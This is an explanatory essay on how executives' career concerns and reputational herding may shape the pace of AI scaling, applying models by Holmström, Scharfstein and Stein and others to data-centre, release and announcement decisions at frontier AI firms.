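# Career concerns and reputational herding in AI scaling decisions

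## Who decides how fast to scale, and why their interests can differ from the firm's

Scaling means making AI systems more capable by spending more on computing power, data and training. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta tend to scale at the same time, building data centres in the same years and releasing models within weeks of one another. The usual explanation is competition between the firms. Another, which economists developed for managers in general well before the AI boom, is that a chief executive has a personal reputation to protect, and the choice that protects that reputation may not be the one that serves the company.

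Managers have career concerns when they care how their current decisions affect other people's estimates of their ability, and therefore their future jobs and pay. These concerns can lead to reputational herding, in which managers copy others despite their own contrary information because dissent would harm their reputations. How much either affects the pace of AI scaling depends first on who makes the decisions and how long they wait to learn whether they were right.

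### Building, releasing, announcing

The slowest decision is how much computing capacity to build or reserve. A data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune (2026), so executives place their orders against a revenue forecast that nobody can yet check. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if he bought capacity on the assumption that this would continue, and revenue then came in a fifth short, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. In an interview covered in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), he described a "real dilemma" between data centres that can take several years to set up and uncertainty about how fast AI's economic value will grow. By the time the results are known, chip prices and rival products have also changed, so it is hard to tell whether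 the executive judged badly or had bad luck.

Releasing a model is quicker. A laboratory usually has a finished model for some time before the public sees it, and its leaders choose how long to hold it back for testing or improvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this delay in a mathematical model of two competing firms. In that model, the longer internal progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it becomes for the two to keep to a slower pace. Users and independent testers compare a released model with its rivals within days. Its effect on revenue takes months to show, and any harm from a shortened testing period may take longer or never be traceable to the release date.

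Executives also decide what spending to announce. Large listed technology companies commonly give capex guidance, a public forecast of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips). Private laboratories announce partnerships with suppliers. Companies can announce deals well before they spend the money. The Decoder, for example, noted that much remained unclear about the deals OpenAI had announced with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD. Amodei told Fortune that such announcements were "kind of frothy", though he competes with OpenAI and has an interest in saying so. Investors react to an announcement within hours, long before anyone can tell whether the data centres were a good investment.

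### Boards, founders and trustees

In a typical listed company, the chief executive and the finance chief draw up the spending plan and the board of directors reviews it. The OECD's corporate governance principles (2015) list reviewing strategy and choosing and paying management among a board's key functions. The board that approves the plan can therefore also dismiss the executives who wrote it. Here, "hired executive" means a chief executive whom the board can dismiss. Founders often protect themselves from dismissal by keeping shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

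A private laboratory has fewer owners than a public company and no duty to publish quarterly results, but its leaders still face oversight. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company had added the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY to its boards. By December, a memo from OpenAI's Greg Brockman had made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, ahead of a stock-market listing planned for 2027, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

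Anthropic shows that whether a company is listed or private is only a rough guide to who can remove its leaders. Its shares began trading publicly in November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, found in the company's filing that a single share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, so public shareholders generally cannot change any outcome. A separate body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can, together with the employees, overrule the trust. Amodei's position therefore depends on the opinions of his co-founders,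 the trustees and the directors they choose, and little on those of fund managers.

### Principals, agents and the firm as a single player

When one person acts on another's behalf, their interests can differ. Economists call the person who delegates the principal and the person who does the work the agent (the word has nothing to do with AI agents). *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes a simple version in which the agent supplies the effort and the principal collects the reward. Because the principal cannot observe the effort directly, the agent has reason to cut corners, which economists call moral hazard. A homeowner has this problem with a builder when plaster hides the work.

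A company's shareholders are the principals, and its chief executive is their agent. In AI scaling, the main agency problem is the choice of investments rather than lack of effort, since few people think the heads of AI companies work too little. Shareholders care about what a data centre will earn. Chief executives care about that too, particularly if they own many shares, but they also care about what others will think of them for the decision. Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns expresses this second interest mathematically.

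Most formal work on AI races leaves the executive out. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, say that models usually treat a firm, however large or complex, as one individual with coherent preferences. By their account, every model in the standard introductions to industrial economics does this except principal-agent models. Race models do the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on theories of patent races from 1979 onwards and on a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats each country as a single actor that either races towards superintelligence or pauses.

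The assumption is easiest to see in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion to the model with hidden progress. In it, two firms each advance their technology until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and each advance of the frontier raises the chance of a disaster that ends profits for both. When that risk is low relative to the gains, each firm continues whatever the other does. When it is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. The paper's opening evidence comes from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered a question about whether he would back a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did, which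 treats the two men's answers as their companies' preferences.

Assuming that the people who run a firm want what its owners want may be harmless. A founder who controls the votes and has most of his wealth in the company may want nearly the same things as the other owners. The assumption also helps show that rivalry alone can produce a race between sensible firms. Anyone who attributes the speed of AI scaling to executives' concern for their reputations therefore has to identify something that ordinary competition doesn't explain.

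Csaszar and Eklund show that a firm's choices could depend on how it combines its executives' judgements. If two executives judge a project independently and each has a 50% chance of approving it, the firm approves it 25% of the time when both must agree and 75% of the time when either can push it through. The rule can therefore make the firm cautious or bold even if both executives judge the project purely on its merits. A concern for reputation, by contrast, changes how they judge it.

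If a company builds a data centre and the customers never come, it loses the money whether or not its rivals made the same mistake. The executive's reputation suffers less if rivals made it too, because outsiders learn little about any one person from an error that everyone made. This sharing of blame is central to the herding model that David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 1990. Delay widens the gap between the executive's interests and the company's. Results take one to two years, so boards and commentators have to judge executives in the meantime by what they can see, which is most easily whether the company is keeping up.

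In an interview with Amodei, the technology podcaster Patel devoted a segment to why Anthropic does not buy more computing power if human-level AI is close. Amodei has defended the company's purchases, in remarks reported by The Decoder, as "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying". He also gave a reason unrelated to appearances, which was that a company that had bought too much would go bankrupt if the expected breakthrough came a year late. The comparison with rivals could reflect concern for his own standing, but an executive who simply needed enough machines to compete would make the same comparison.

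### What counts as herding

In everyday speech, herding means any crowd doing the same thing, but economists define it more narrowly. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, require that the similarity come from people directly or indirectly influencing one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say an investor herds if she would not have invested without knowing what others had done, but invests once she learns that they have. She also herds if she would have invested, but doesn't once she learns that others haven't. Herding is hard to prove because this test depends on a choice she never actually made.

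Concern for reputation is one reason a decision-maker's interests can differ from the firm's. For example, an office worker booking lunch may know a better caterer than the one every other department uses, but book the usual one anyway because people would blame her for bad food only if she had made an unusual choice. She copies the other departments against her own information, and the office gets a worse lunch as a result.

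In an information cascade, people copy others because others' choices seem to carry better information than their own, and reputation plays no part. A traveller passes an empty restaurant that a guidebook recommends and joins the queue next door, reasoning that so many diners must know something. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe investors who decide one after another. Each has a private signal about the investment and can see what earlier investors did. Angela goes first and follows her signal. Bob weighs her choice against his own signal. If both invest, Claire can infer that Angela's signal was good and that Bob's probably was, which outweighs even a bad signal of her own. She therefore invests whatever her signal, so David learns nothing new from her choice. He is in the same position as Claire and also invests whatever his signal, as does everyone after him.

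The group can be wrong even when everyone in it reasons well. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong about 43% of the time, only slightly better than the 45% error rate of a person acting alone. In AI, the head of one lab might see a rival place a huge chip order and infer that the rival's experiments had gone well.

Strategic complementarity arises when a rival's investment raises the return on one's own, and it can occur without reputational concerns or hidden information. Hirshleifer and Teoh give the example of joining Facebook, which has little point unless many other people join. *Racing to Ruin* assumes a mild form of complementarity, in which the percentage gain in profit from a further advance is at least as large when the rival is further ahead. If that is right, a firm has good commercial reasons to speed up when its competitor does. It would be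 rash to ignore such direct effects on payoffs among companies selling similar models to the same customers, although Bikhchandani and Sharma set them aside as unimportant for herding in financial markets.

Hirshleifer and Teoh class reputational herding as a case in which payoffs depend on what others do, which is formally correct because the manager gains by matching the crowd. But the manager's payoff can differ from the company's. Under strategic complementarity, the company itself earns more by following others. In a cascade, the manager who follows others is doing the best he or she can for the company with the information available. Of these three reasons to follow, only reputation can let the manager gain while the company loses.

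Firms can make similar choices without copying one another because they are responding to the same news. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding, and their example is a sudden rise in interest rates that leads many investors to hold fewer shares. AI companies also receive much of the same news. They learn at about the same time that a new generation of chips works, or that customers will pay for a new kind of product, and might well all expand in response without considering what the others are doing. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to tell this apart from real herding. Researchers can try to remove the effect of public news and see whether any similarity remains, but what remains could be due to a cascade or a concern for reputation, and it is difficult to say which without data on what the decision-makers expected.

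### The question

Would an executive with the same information, rivals and profit prospects scale less, or at different times, if the decision could not change anyone's opinion of his or her ability? An executive caught in a cascade would still copy others, and one responding to strategic complementarity or shared news would still build. The spending or release date would change only to the extent that concern for reputation had influenced it.

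The company's reputation is separate from the executive's own. If a leading model attracts customers and researchers, the company benefits, and an executive who pursues that lead is serving shareholders. Pay is also a separate motive, at least in principle. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish managers who imitate because their contracts reward it from those who imitate to protect their reputations, although a chief executive with a large bonus and a nervous board may have both motives.

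Career concerns might also lead a cautious executive to build too little, because a large data centre standing empty is a conspicuous failure. Hirshleifer and Teoh point out that theories of reputation offer explanations both for why managers follow a crowd and for why some leave it. Economists call leaving the crowd in order to look capable "anti-herding". A laboratory chief who publicly calls rivals reckless might be doing this, or might simply believe they are reckless.

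## Career concerns: how managers' reputations distort investment

In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that firms need not worry much about idle managers, because managers who want good jobs later will work hard now to look able. Two years later Bengt Holmström formalized the argument, in a paper reprinted in 1999, and found that it holds only under narrow conditions. Most of his paper is about effort, but a shorter part on investment matters more for AI scaling. Both parts rest on the idea that the market keeps revising its opinion of a manager.

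### Talent, effort and luck

In the model, a manager's output each year is a simple sum:

output = talent + effort + luck

Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's talent. The market, meaning every firm that might hire the manager, starts with a shared estimate of it. Output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and luck averages zero. Only the manager knows how much effort went in, so outsiders see the output and have to guess how much each part contributed. Firms compete for managers and pay them in advance, so each year's pay equals the output the market expects, which is its estimate of talent plus the effort it expects from the manager.

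At the end of the year the market subtracts the expected effort from the output. What remains, z, is talent plus luck. Since the market can't tell how much of z is luck, it moves its estimate only part of the way towards it:

new estimate = (h × m + k × z) / (h + k)

Here m is the old estimate and h is its precision, which is higher when the market is more certain. k is the precision of a single year's result, which is higher when luck matters less. If the old estimate is 10, the market expects 2 units of effort, and output is 16, then z, output minus expected effort, is 14. With h and k both equal to 1, the estimate rises to 12. Each year of results adds k to h, so three years later h would be 4, and the same result would raise an estimate of 10 only to 10.8.

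Effort pays because outsiders can mistake it for talent. One extra unit this year raises next year's estimate, and with it next year's pay, by k/(h + k). It raises pay the year after by k/(h + 2k), and so on. If β is today's value of a dollar received next year, the manager goes on working harder until the cost of a little more effort equals

β × k/(h + k) + β² × k/(h + 2k) + β³ × k/(h + 3k) + …

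Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, found that Holmström started this sum a year too early, but his conclusions still hold after the correction.

Hermalin and Weisbach calculate the sum for a ten-year career with β = 0.9 and both precisions equal to 1. In the first year it is about 1.35, so effort worth $1 to the firm earns the manager about $1.35 in later pay, and the manager works harder than is efficient. The sum falls to about 0.49 in the fifth year, 0.09 in the ninth and zero in the last. The incentive fades partly because fewer years of pay remain and partly because the market is already fairly sure of the manager's ability.

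This effort doesn't deceive the market, which understands the manager's incentives, predicts the effort correctly, and subtracts it when judging talent. But a manager who worked less would suffer, because the market would still subtract the effort it expected and mistake the shortfall for a lack of talent. Hermalin and Weisbach compare the manager to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

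Holmström also considered talent that drifts over time. The market then never finishes learning about a manager's talent, so the career incentive persists. That version may suit AI better, since a good decision in 2022 about which systems to build is weak evidence of good judgement in 2026.

Economists can't measure effort, so they have tested the model indirectly by checking whether pay follows past results, and they have found that it does. In a 1995 study that Hermalin and Weisbach review, Boschen and Smith found that a good year raises a chief executive's pay for the next four or five years, and that the total effect is about ten times the effect in the year itself. Lim and colleagues (2016) estimated that when a typical hedge fund earns a good return, the future fees from the new money it attracts are worth about three times the manager's direct reward for that return.

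### An investment as a test of talent

Managers can also show talent in the investments they choose, and here Holmström found that their interests can conflict with the firm's even if they work as hard as the firm wants. He assumed that a manager is either talented or not, and that talented managers' investments succeed more often.

Suppose the market gives a manager a 50% chance of being talented, and a project would succeed 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% of the time under any other. The project then has a 60% chance of success. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, success would raise the manager's reputation to 67% and failure would lower it to 25%. Weighted by the chances of success and failure, these average 50%, the manager's starting reputation. The same holds for any other odds, because if the market expected the investment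 to improve its opinion of the manager on average, it would already hold the better opinion.

A manager whose pay rises in proportion to reputation gains nothing on average by investing but takes on risk, so a risk-averse manager will prefer not to invest. The project's return to the company doesn't affect this choice, because the manager's future pay depends only on what the result reveals about the manager's talent. Holmström assumed that only the manager sees which projects are available, so the manager can always report that none was worth doing. Hermalin and Weisbach conclude that a risk-averse manager in this position never invests.

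The same concern affects which projects a manager prefers. Unlike the project above, another might succeed 62% of the time under a talented manager and 58% of the time otherwise. Its overall chance of success is again 60%, so if the payoffs match, the company has no reason to prefer either. But this project changes the manager's reputation only to 0.52 if it succeeds or 0.48 if it fails. The manager will much prefer it, because failure would look like bad luck. By this logic, an AI executive would feel safer betting on demand for AI in general than on the company's own unusual design, even if the odds were the same.

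### When only the manager knows the odds

In that example the manager could prove a project's odds to the board. Holmström then dropped this assumption and found that even a manager who doesn't mind risk will hold back from investing.

A company has one project, which earns it 1 if it succeeds and loses it 1 if it fails. The chance of success is one half under an untalented manager and s under a talented one, where s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The manager sees s but doesn't know whether he or she is talented. The company gains on average whenever s is above one half, so suppose the market assumes that managers invest in exactly those cases. The average s among the projects that go ahead is then three quarters.

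The manager again starts with a reputation of one half. The market expects a talented manager to succeed 75% of the time and an untalented one 50% of the time, so a success raises the manager's reputation to 0.60 and a failure lowers it to 0.33. If the project's s is just above one half, success is about as likely as failure, and investing leads to an average reputation of 0.47. Doing nothing keeps it at 0.50. The manager holds back because the market will judge the result as if the project were average, and the manager knows it is worse than that.

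With these numbers, the manager breaks even only when s reaches 0.75, the average the market had assumed, so managers with s between 0.50 and 0.75 drop out. The projects that still go ahead are then better than the market had thought. Once the market realises this, it judges failure more harshly, which drives out the next group of managers.

| Lowest s at which the market assumes managers invest | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Average reputation for a manager at that s | Lowest s at which managers would actually invest |
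| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.875 |
| 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.9375 |

The threshold keeps rising until nobody invests. Holmström likened this to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers offer a price based on average quality, owners of good cars withdraw, and the average falls until trade stops. In Holmström's model, managers drop the worse-than-average projects, which raises the standard for the rest. A company that could have expected to gain 0.125 from each such opportunity gains nothing.

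Taken alone, the model predicts that an executive who worries about how others rate his or her judgement will build fewer data centres than shareholders want. The extreme result, in which investment stops, is clearly wrong for AI companies. The milder prediction is harder to rule out, because a company can build a great deal and still build less than it would under an executive with no reputation at stake.

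There is some evidence of the milder effect among chief executives in general. *How Do CEOs Make Investment Decisions in Their Early Years of Tenure?* reports that chief executives are more likely to underinvest early in their tenure, when the market knows least about their ability. The problem is most evident among outsiders, interim appointees and executives of low ability. The result for low-ability executives is a little ambiguous, because they may simply find fewer good projects.

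Holmström's result also depends on what the manager and others know. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* (Chen, 2015) shows that managers reveal a project's quality, and the company gets the investment it wants, if they can prove that quality and know no more than anyone else about their own ability. The head of an AI laboratory can show directors the results of internal experiments, which may prevent much of the distortion inside the company, but outside investors see far less of this evidence.

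### What could reverse the prediction

Holmström pointed out that managers would mind the gamble less if their rewards rose steeply with perceived talent. The manager above can invest, with even odds of a reputation of 0.60 or 0.33, or be certain of 0.50 by not investing. If pay rises with the square of reputation, investing still gives lower expected pay, 0.236 against 0.250. If pay rises with the cube, investing comes out slightly ahead. A single large prize has a stronger effect. If a coveted job goes only to people with a reputation above 0.55, the manager has an even chance of getting it by investing and no chance otherwise.

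Chief executives' pay does seem to be lopsided in this way. Hermalin and Weisbach cite Taylor's 2013 estimate that chief executives capture about half of any rise in their firm's value that comes from good news about them, while bad news barely reduces their pay. Boards in the AI industry have added very large grants of stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Options gain value when the shares rise but can't be worth less than zero. According to *Meta a attribué à six cadres des options*, a French trade-press article from 2026, Meta gave six executives options worth up to $921 million each while raising its spending on AI. *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Oracle's share price had fallen below the purchase price in all of the options it gave them by the end of its fiscal year. Executives in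 that position have little more to lose on the options if a further bet fails, and a lot to gain if it succeeds. Holmström and Joan Ricart i Costa showed in 1986 that option-like pay can lead managers to overinvest.

Options, though, reward a rise in the share price and only indirectly reward a good reputation. A better sign of a reputation's value is the $1.2 billion that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised for a new company, according to a Financial Times report carried on the *Startups* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. Steep rewards for reputation plausibly push hired executives towards more scaling if they hope for a bigger job or a company of their own. They have less effect on people already at the top of the field, because another success can hardly raise their standing and a conspicuous failure could lower it a good deal.

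Holmström also suggested that managers may know more about their own talent than the market does. A manager who feels undervalued would then take risks to prove the market wrong. Chen modelled this and found that a manager who privately knows his or her ability always invests too much in risky projects, however pay varies with reputation. Able managers are more likely to succeed with the risky project, so choosing the safe one suggests low ability. In Chen's model, the manager's reputation is higher after a risky project that fails than after a safe choice.

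Founders and long-serving laboratory heads might well know more than the market about their own ability. Chen expects this of people who have gained experience and who work at arm's length from those who judge them, as the self-employed do. But their private knowledge is mostly about how well their systems are performing in development. Knowledge of the project alone would make them cautious, like the manager in Holmström's model. It is also no longer obvious that building more shows confidence, now that so many companies are doing it.

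Evidence from other industries is mixed. Li, Low and Makhija (2017), in *Career concerns and the busy life of the young CEO*, found that younger chief executives expand more boldly than older ones, which is hard to explain if career concerns simply cause underinvestment. They also sell and close businesses more boldly, apparently without harming efficiency. In a 2011 working paper, Li and colleagues said this boldness was consistent with an attempt to signal confidence. But youth has other effects. Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that around the peak of the dot-com bubble, younger fund managers held more technology stocks than older ones, relative to funds of the same style, and attributed this to inexperience.

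In both of Holmström's examples, doing nothing is safe because nobody learns what the manager passed up. Hired AI executives rarely have that protection. Any large company can order chips, so an executive can't credibly claim that there was nothing to invest in. And when a rival's investment succeeds, everyone can see what the cautious executive turned down.

Suppose a large data centre is equally likely to be a good or bad idea. Able executives judge it correctly 80% of the time and others 50% of the time. An executive's reputation is the probability the market assigns to their being able, which starts here at 0.50. If the executive declines to build, their reputation falls to 0.29 if a rival's data centre succeeds and rises to 0.62 if it fails. The rival's result therefore makes declining as risky for the executive's reputation as building.

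That change alone doesn't produce too much investment. An executive who judges the project to be good has a 65% chance of being right. Building gives an average reputation of 0.50 and declining gives 0.40, so the executive builds. Shareholders also want to build if a success earns the company as much as a failure loses. Overinvestment can occur when a failure loses more than a success earns. If a success earns 1 and a failure loses 2, building loses the company 0.05 on average, but it still gives the executive a better average reputation than declining.

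Hermalin and Weisbach show that managers can feel this pressure even without rivals. In their example, a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 2, and only able managers have any information about which is which. If shareholders take inaction as a sign of an unable manager, everyone invests, including unable managers, who pick at random and lose half a unit on average. If shareholders instead take investing as that sign, nobody invests. Either belief leads managers to act in a way that confirms it, and the example gives no reason to expect one over the other. In AI, rivals' visible results give outsiders a reason to hold the first belief.

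Reputational pressure is likely to be greater over releases than over data centres, because executives can be compared with their rivals much sooner. The harm to an executive of being seen to hold back also depends on whether boards actually dismiss those who fall behind. An executive who can see what a rival is doing may also simply copy it, which is possible in Scharfstein and Stein's model with two managers but not in Holmström's model with one.

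Reputation can also make managers slow to stop a project. Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study a manager who learns privately how a project is going, while the market sees only whether it continues. Quitting would signal failure, so the manager runs the project for too long. When the private news consists of losses, as with a bank whose borrower defaults, the manager abandons the project only if the losses arrive early. After a certain date, the market thinks so well of the project that the manager continues it even while knowing it is bad. In that case, higher initial expectations lead to more waste, so a boom makes the problem worse. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, also find that managers can become reluctant to change course. Their managers want to look like fast learners, so they exaggerate their own information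 at first and later become unwilling to change their investments when new information arrives. An AI executive could thus be slow to begin a large building programme, as Holmström's model implies, and then slow to cut it back.

All these effects depend on other people having some power over the executive's future, which they don't always have. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, shows that entities through which Mark Zuckerberg holds his shares had about 56.1% of the votes in October 2026. They used those votes to approve a new class of shares by written consent, without needing any other shareholder's vote. Zuckerberg may still care what people think of him, and a poor reputation could make it harder for Meta to recruit researchers. But he can't lose his job because of the market's estimate of his talent, which sets the manager's pay in Holmström's model.

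## Reputational herding: why following a rival can protect a manager

In chapter 12 of *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes argued that a long-term investor tends to look eccentric to the boards and committees that oversee the money. If he does well, they put it down to rashness, and if he does badly in the short run, they show him little mercy. Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

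*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that a rational labour market can mark down a manager for standing alone. This looks perverse, since an employer who wants able managers ought to prefer the one who was right, however unusual the route. In the model, copying is wasteful for society but rational for managers who worry about their reputations. Holmström's manager faces the market alone and has reason to be cautious. Adding a second manager lets the market compare the two, which shifts the incentive from caution to imitation.

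### Two managers in turn

In the model, two managers at different companies decide, one after the other, whether to invest in the same kind of project. The project makes money in a boom and loses it in a bust. Before deciding, each manager receives a private signal, good or bad, about which is coming. Managers are either "smart" or "dumb". A smart manager's signal is informative and a dumb manager's is noise, but managers can't tell which kind they have received, so they don't know their own type. The follower sees the leader's decision but not the leader's signal. The managers care only about the market's opinion of them, which the market revises after the boom or bust based on both decisions and the outcome.

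The result also depends on the assumption that smart managers' signals tend to agree even when they are wrong. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), a set of seminar slides, describes smart managers as seeing a piece of the same truth and dumb ones as seeing unrelated noise. Nobody can foresee everything that determines whether an investment succeeds. A sudden fall in the computing power needed to run AI models, for instance, could leave data centres empty and prove all the best forecasters wrong at once. Two managers who make the same mistake can share the blame because both may be smart, whereas one who errs alone has no such excuse.

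### The follower's arithmetic

Suppose half of all managers are smart, and boom and bust are equally likely. A smart manager's signal about which will come is right 80% of the time, and a dumb manager's is right 50% of the time. Two smart managers always see the same signal. In any other pair, the two signals are independent, conditional on whether a boom or a bust follows.

The leader faces the same choice as the executive in the data-centre example above, with a 65% chance of being right and a reputation afterwards of 0.62 if right or 0.29 if wrong. The leader also does best to follow the signal, so everyone watching can work out what the signal was from the leader's decision.

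If the leader invests, we can work out how the market will judge the follower by considering 1,600 hypothetical pairs of managers who meet a boom and 1,600 who meet a bust. Each group has 400 pairs of every combination of types. The table gives the number of pairs in which the leader's signal was good. In a boom, for example, the 400 pairs with a dumb leader and a smart follower include 400 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 160 with two good signals.

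| Types in the pair | Boom, both signals good | Boom, follower's signal bad | Bust, both signals good | Bust, follower's signal bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both smart | 320 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Only the follower smart | 160 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Only the leader smart | 160 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Both dumb | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All pairs | 740 | 300 | 260 | 300 |
| Pairs with a smart follower | 480 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
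| Follower's reputation | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The bottom row shows how the market rates followers if they act on their signals. A follower who invests with the leader is rated 0.65 (480 out of 740) if both are right and 0.46 if both are wrong. A follower who refuses is rated 0.53 if only the follower is right and 0.13 if only the leader is right.

If the follower's signal is bad, it cancels the leader's good one, so boom and bust are again equally likely. If the follower refuses to invest, the market's estimate of the probability that the follower is smart becomes 0.13 or 0.53, an average of 0.33. The same average follows from the fact that two smart managers never disagree. A disagreement therefore leaves three equally likely combinations, and the follower is smart in only one of them. If the follower invests and the market takes this as evidence of a good signal, the estimate becomes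 0.65 or 0.46, an average of 0.56, so the follower invests.

The market can foresee this. Once it expects every follower to invest regardless of the signal, investing reveals nothing about the follower, whose reputation stays at the original 0.50 in a boom or a bust. That is still better than 0.33, as long as the market continues to treat a refusal to invest as evidence of a bad signal. The follower therefore has no reason to stop copying, and the market has no reason to change its expectations.

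Copying the leader can lose money for the follower's company. Suppose the project gains 100 in a boom and loses 120 in a bust. A leader with a good signal expects 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 120 = 23, so investing benefits the leader's company. For a follower with a bad signal, the project loses 10 on average. Followers get a bad signal in 600 of the 1,600 cases in the table, so copying costs the follower's company 3.75 on average each time a leader invests. If a bust lost 180 instead, the leader would still expect to gain 2, but a follower with a bad signal would lose 40 on average by copying. Copying also makes it more likely that both managers are wrong. If both acted on their own signals, this would happen about 16% of the time. When the follower copies, both are wrong whenever the leader is, which is 35% of the time.

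Keynes's remark does not quite hold in this example, because succeeding unconventionally (0.53) beats failing conventionally (0.46). The follower conforms because failing unconventionally is much worse than either. The order reverses if smart managers are less accurate. When their signals are right 70% of the time, being wrong together earns 0.53 and being right alone earns 0.47. The two are equal at exactly 75%, and below that Keynes's remark holds. If even smart managers often err, a shared mistake is weak evidence of being dumb, while a disagreement still proves that at least one of the two managers is. Few people would claim 75% accuracy about the demand for AI several years ahead, so Keynes's remark may well hold for data centres.

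### Matching a rival's build-out

A hired chief executive might have to decide whether to follow a rival that has announced an enormous programme of data centres. The executive's own staff have studied customers' orders and doubt that the demand will come.

| | Demand for AI booms | Demand disappoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive matches the rival | 0.65 (right together) | 0.46 (wrong together) |
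| Executive holds back | 0.13 (wrong alone) | 0.53 (right alone) |

If the executive matches the rival and demand disappoints, both companies write off buildings and chips, but the directors can see that a well-regarded competitor made the same call, so the executive's reputation falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. If the executive holds back and demand booms, the company turns customers away while the rival signs them up, and the board can easily blame the executive's judgement.

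An executive who holds back and turns out to be right gains little reputation. The directors know that the two executives disagreed, so at least one of them was guessing. The bust makes it more likely that the rival was the one guessing, but the cautious executive may just have been lucky. By dissenting, the executive therefore risks losing 0.37 of reputation for a possible gain of 0.03.

The follower in the model is indifferent to the company's money. Moreno de Barreda points out that the choice is pure cheap talk for the manager, who loses no money either way. Real executives, however, own shares. In the example, an executive who also cares about profit will refuse the project once a loss of 10 to the company matters more to them than a fall in reputation from 0.50 to 0.33. A founder with most of his wealth in the firm could easily meet that condition, but a recently hired executive with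 a modest shareholding might not.

The model also fixes the order of moves. The leader's reputation ends up at either 0.62 or 0.29, while the copying follower's is certain to be 0.50. The averages are equal, so a manager who dislikes risk would rather go second. AI companies choose their own timing, and some leaders that look bold may be unable to wait. The model also assumes that the follower's project earns the same whether or not the leader invests. If the project earned more when the leader invested (strategic complementarity), the company would have its own reason to match the rival, and the executive's private motive would be much harder to detect.

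Scharfstein and Stein also discussed decisions within firms. A vice-president who speaks in a planning meeting after a respected colleague has backed the larger cluster of chips is in much the same position as the follower.

### Do smart managers have to agree?

Scharfstein and Stein wrote that their results would fail if smart managers' signals were independent. In that case, the leader's choice would not directly affect how the market rates the follower. With the numbers above, the follower would get 0.62 for being right and 0.29 for being wrong, whether or not the two managers made the same choice. After a good signal for the leader and a bad one for the follower, boom and bust are equally likely, so both choices average 0.45 and the follower has no reason to copy the leader instead of acting on their own signal.

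Ten years later Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment under the same title, showed that this depends on a coincidence. The original model contains a condition that makes smart and dumb managers equally likely to receive a good signal:

z = α × p + (1 − α) × q

Here α is the chance of a boom, p and q are a smart manager's chances of a good signal in a boom and in a bust, and z is a dumb manager's chance of a good signal in either. With p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and z = 0.5, the condition holds only if α is one half. It ensures that managers learn nothing about their own ability from the signal, but Ottaviani and Sørensen found no clear reason for imposing it. It also can't hold for the follower, because the leader's choice has already shifted the odds of a boom.

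Suppose a boom starts out 60% likely and all signals are independent. A good signal raises the leader's estimate to 74% and a bad one lowers it to 45%, so the leader still follows the signal. After the leader invests, a follower with a bad signal also estimates 60%. If the market expects the follower to act honestly on its own signal, investing gives an average reputation of 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.48, and refusing gives 0.42. If the market expects everyone to follow, investing gives 0.50 and refusing gives 0.42. In both cases the follower copies the leader because a manager who wants to look accurate backs the more likely outcome, and sharing the blame plays no part.

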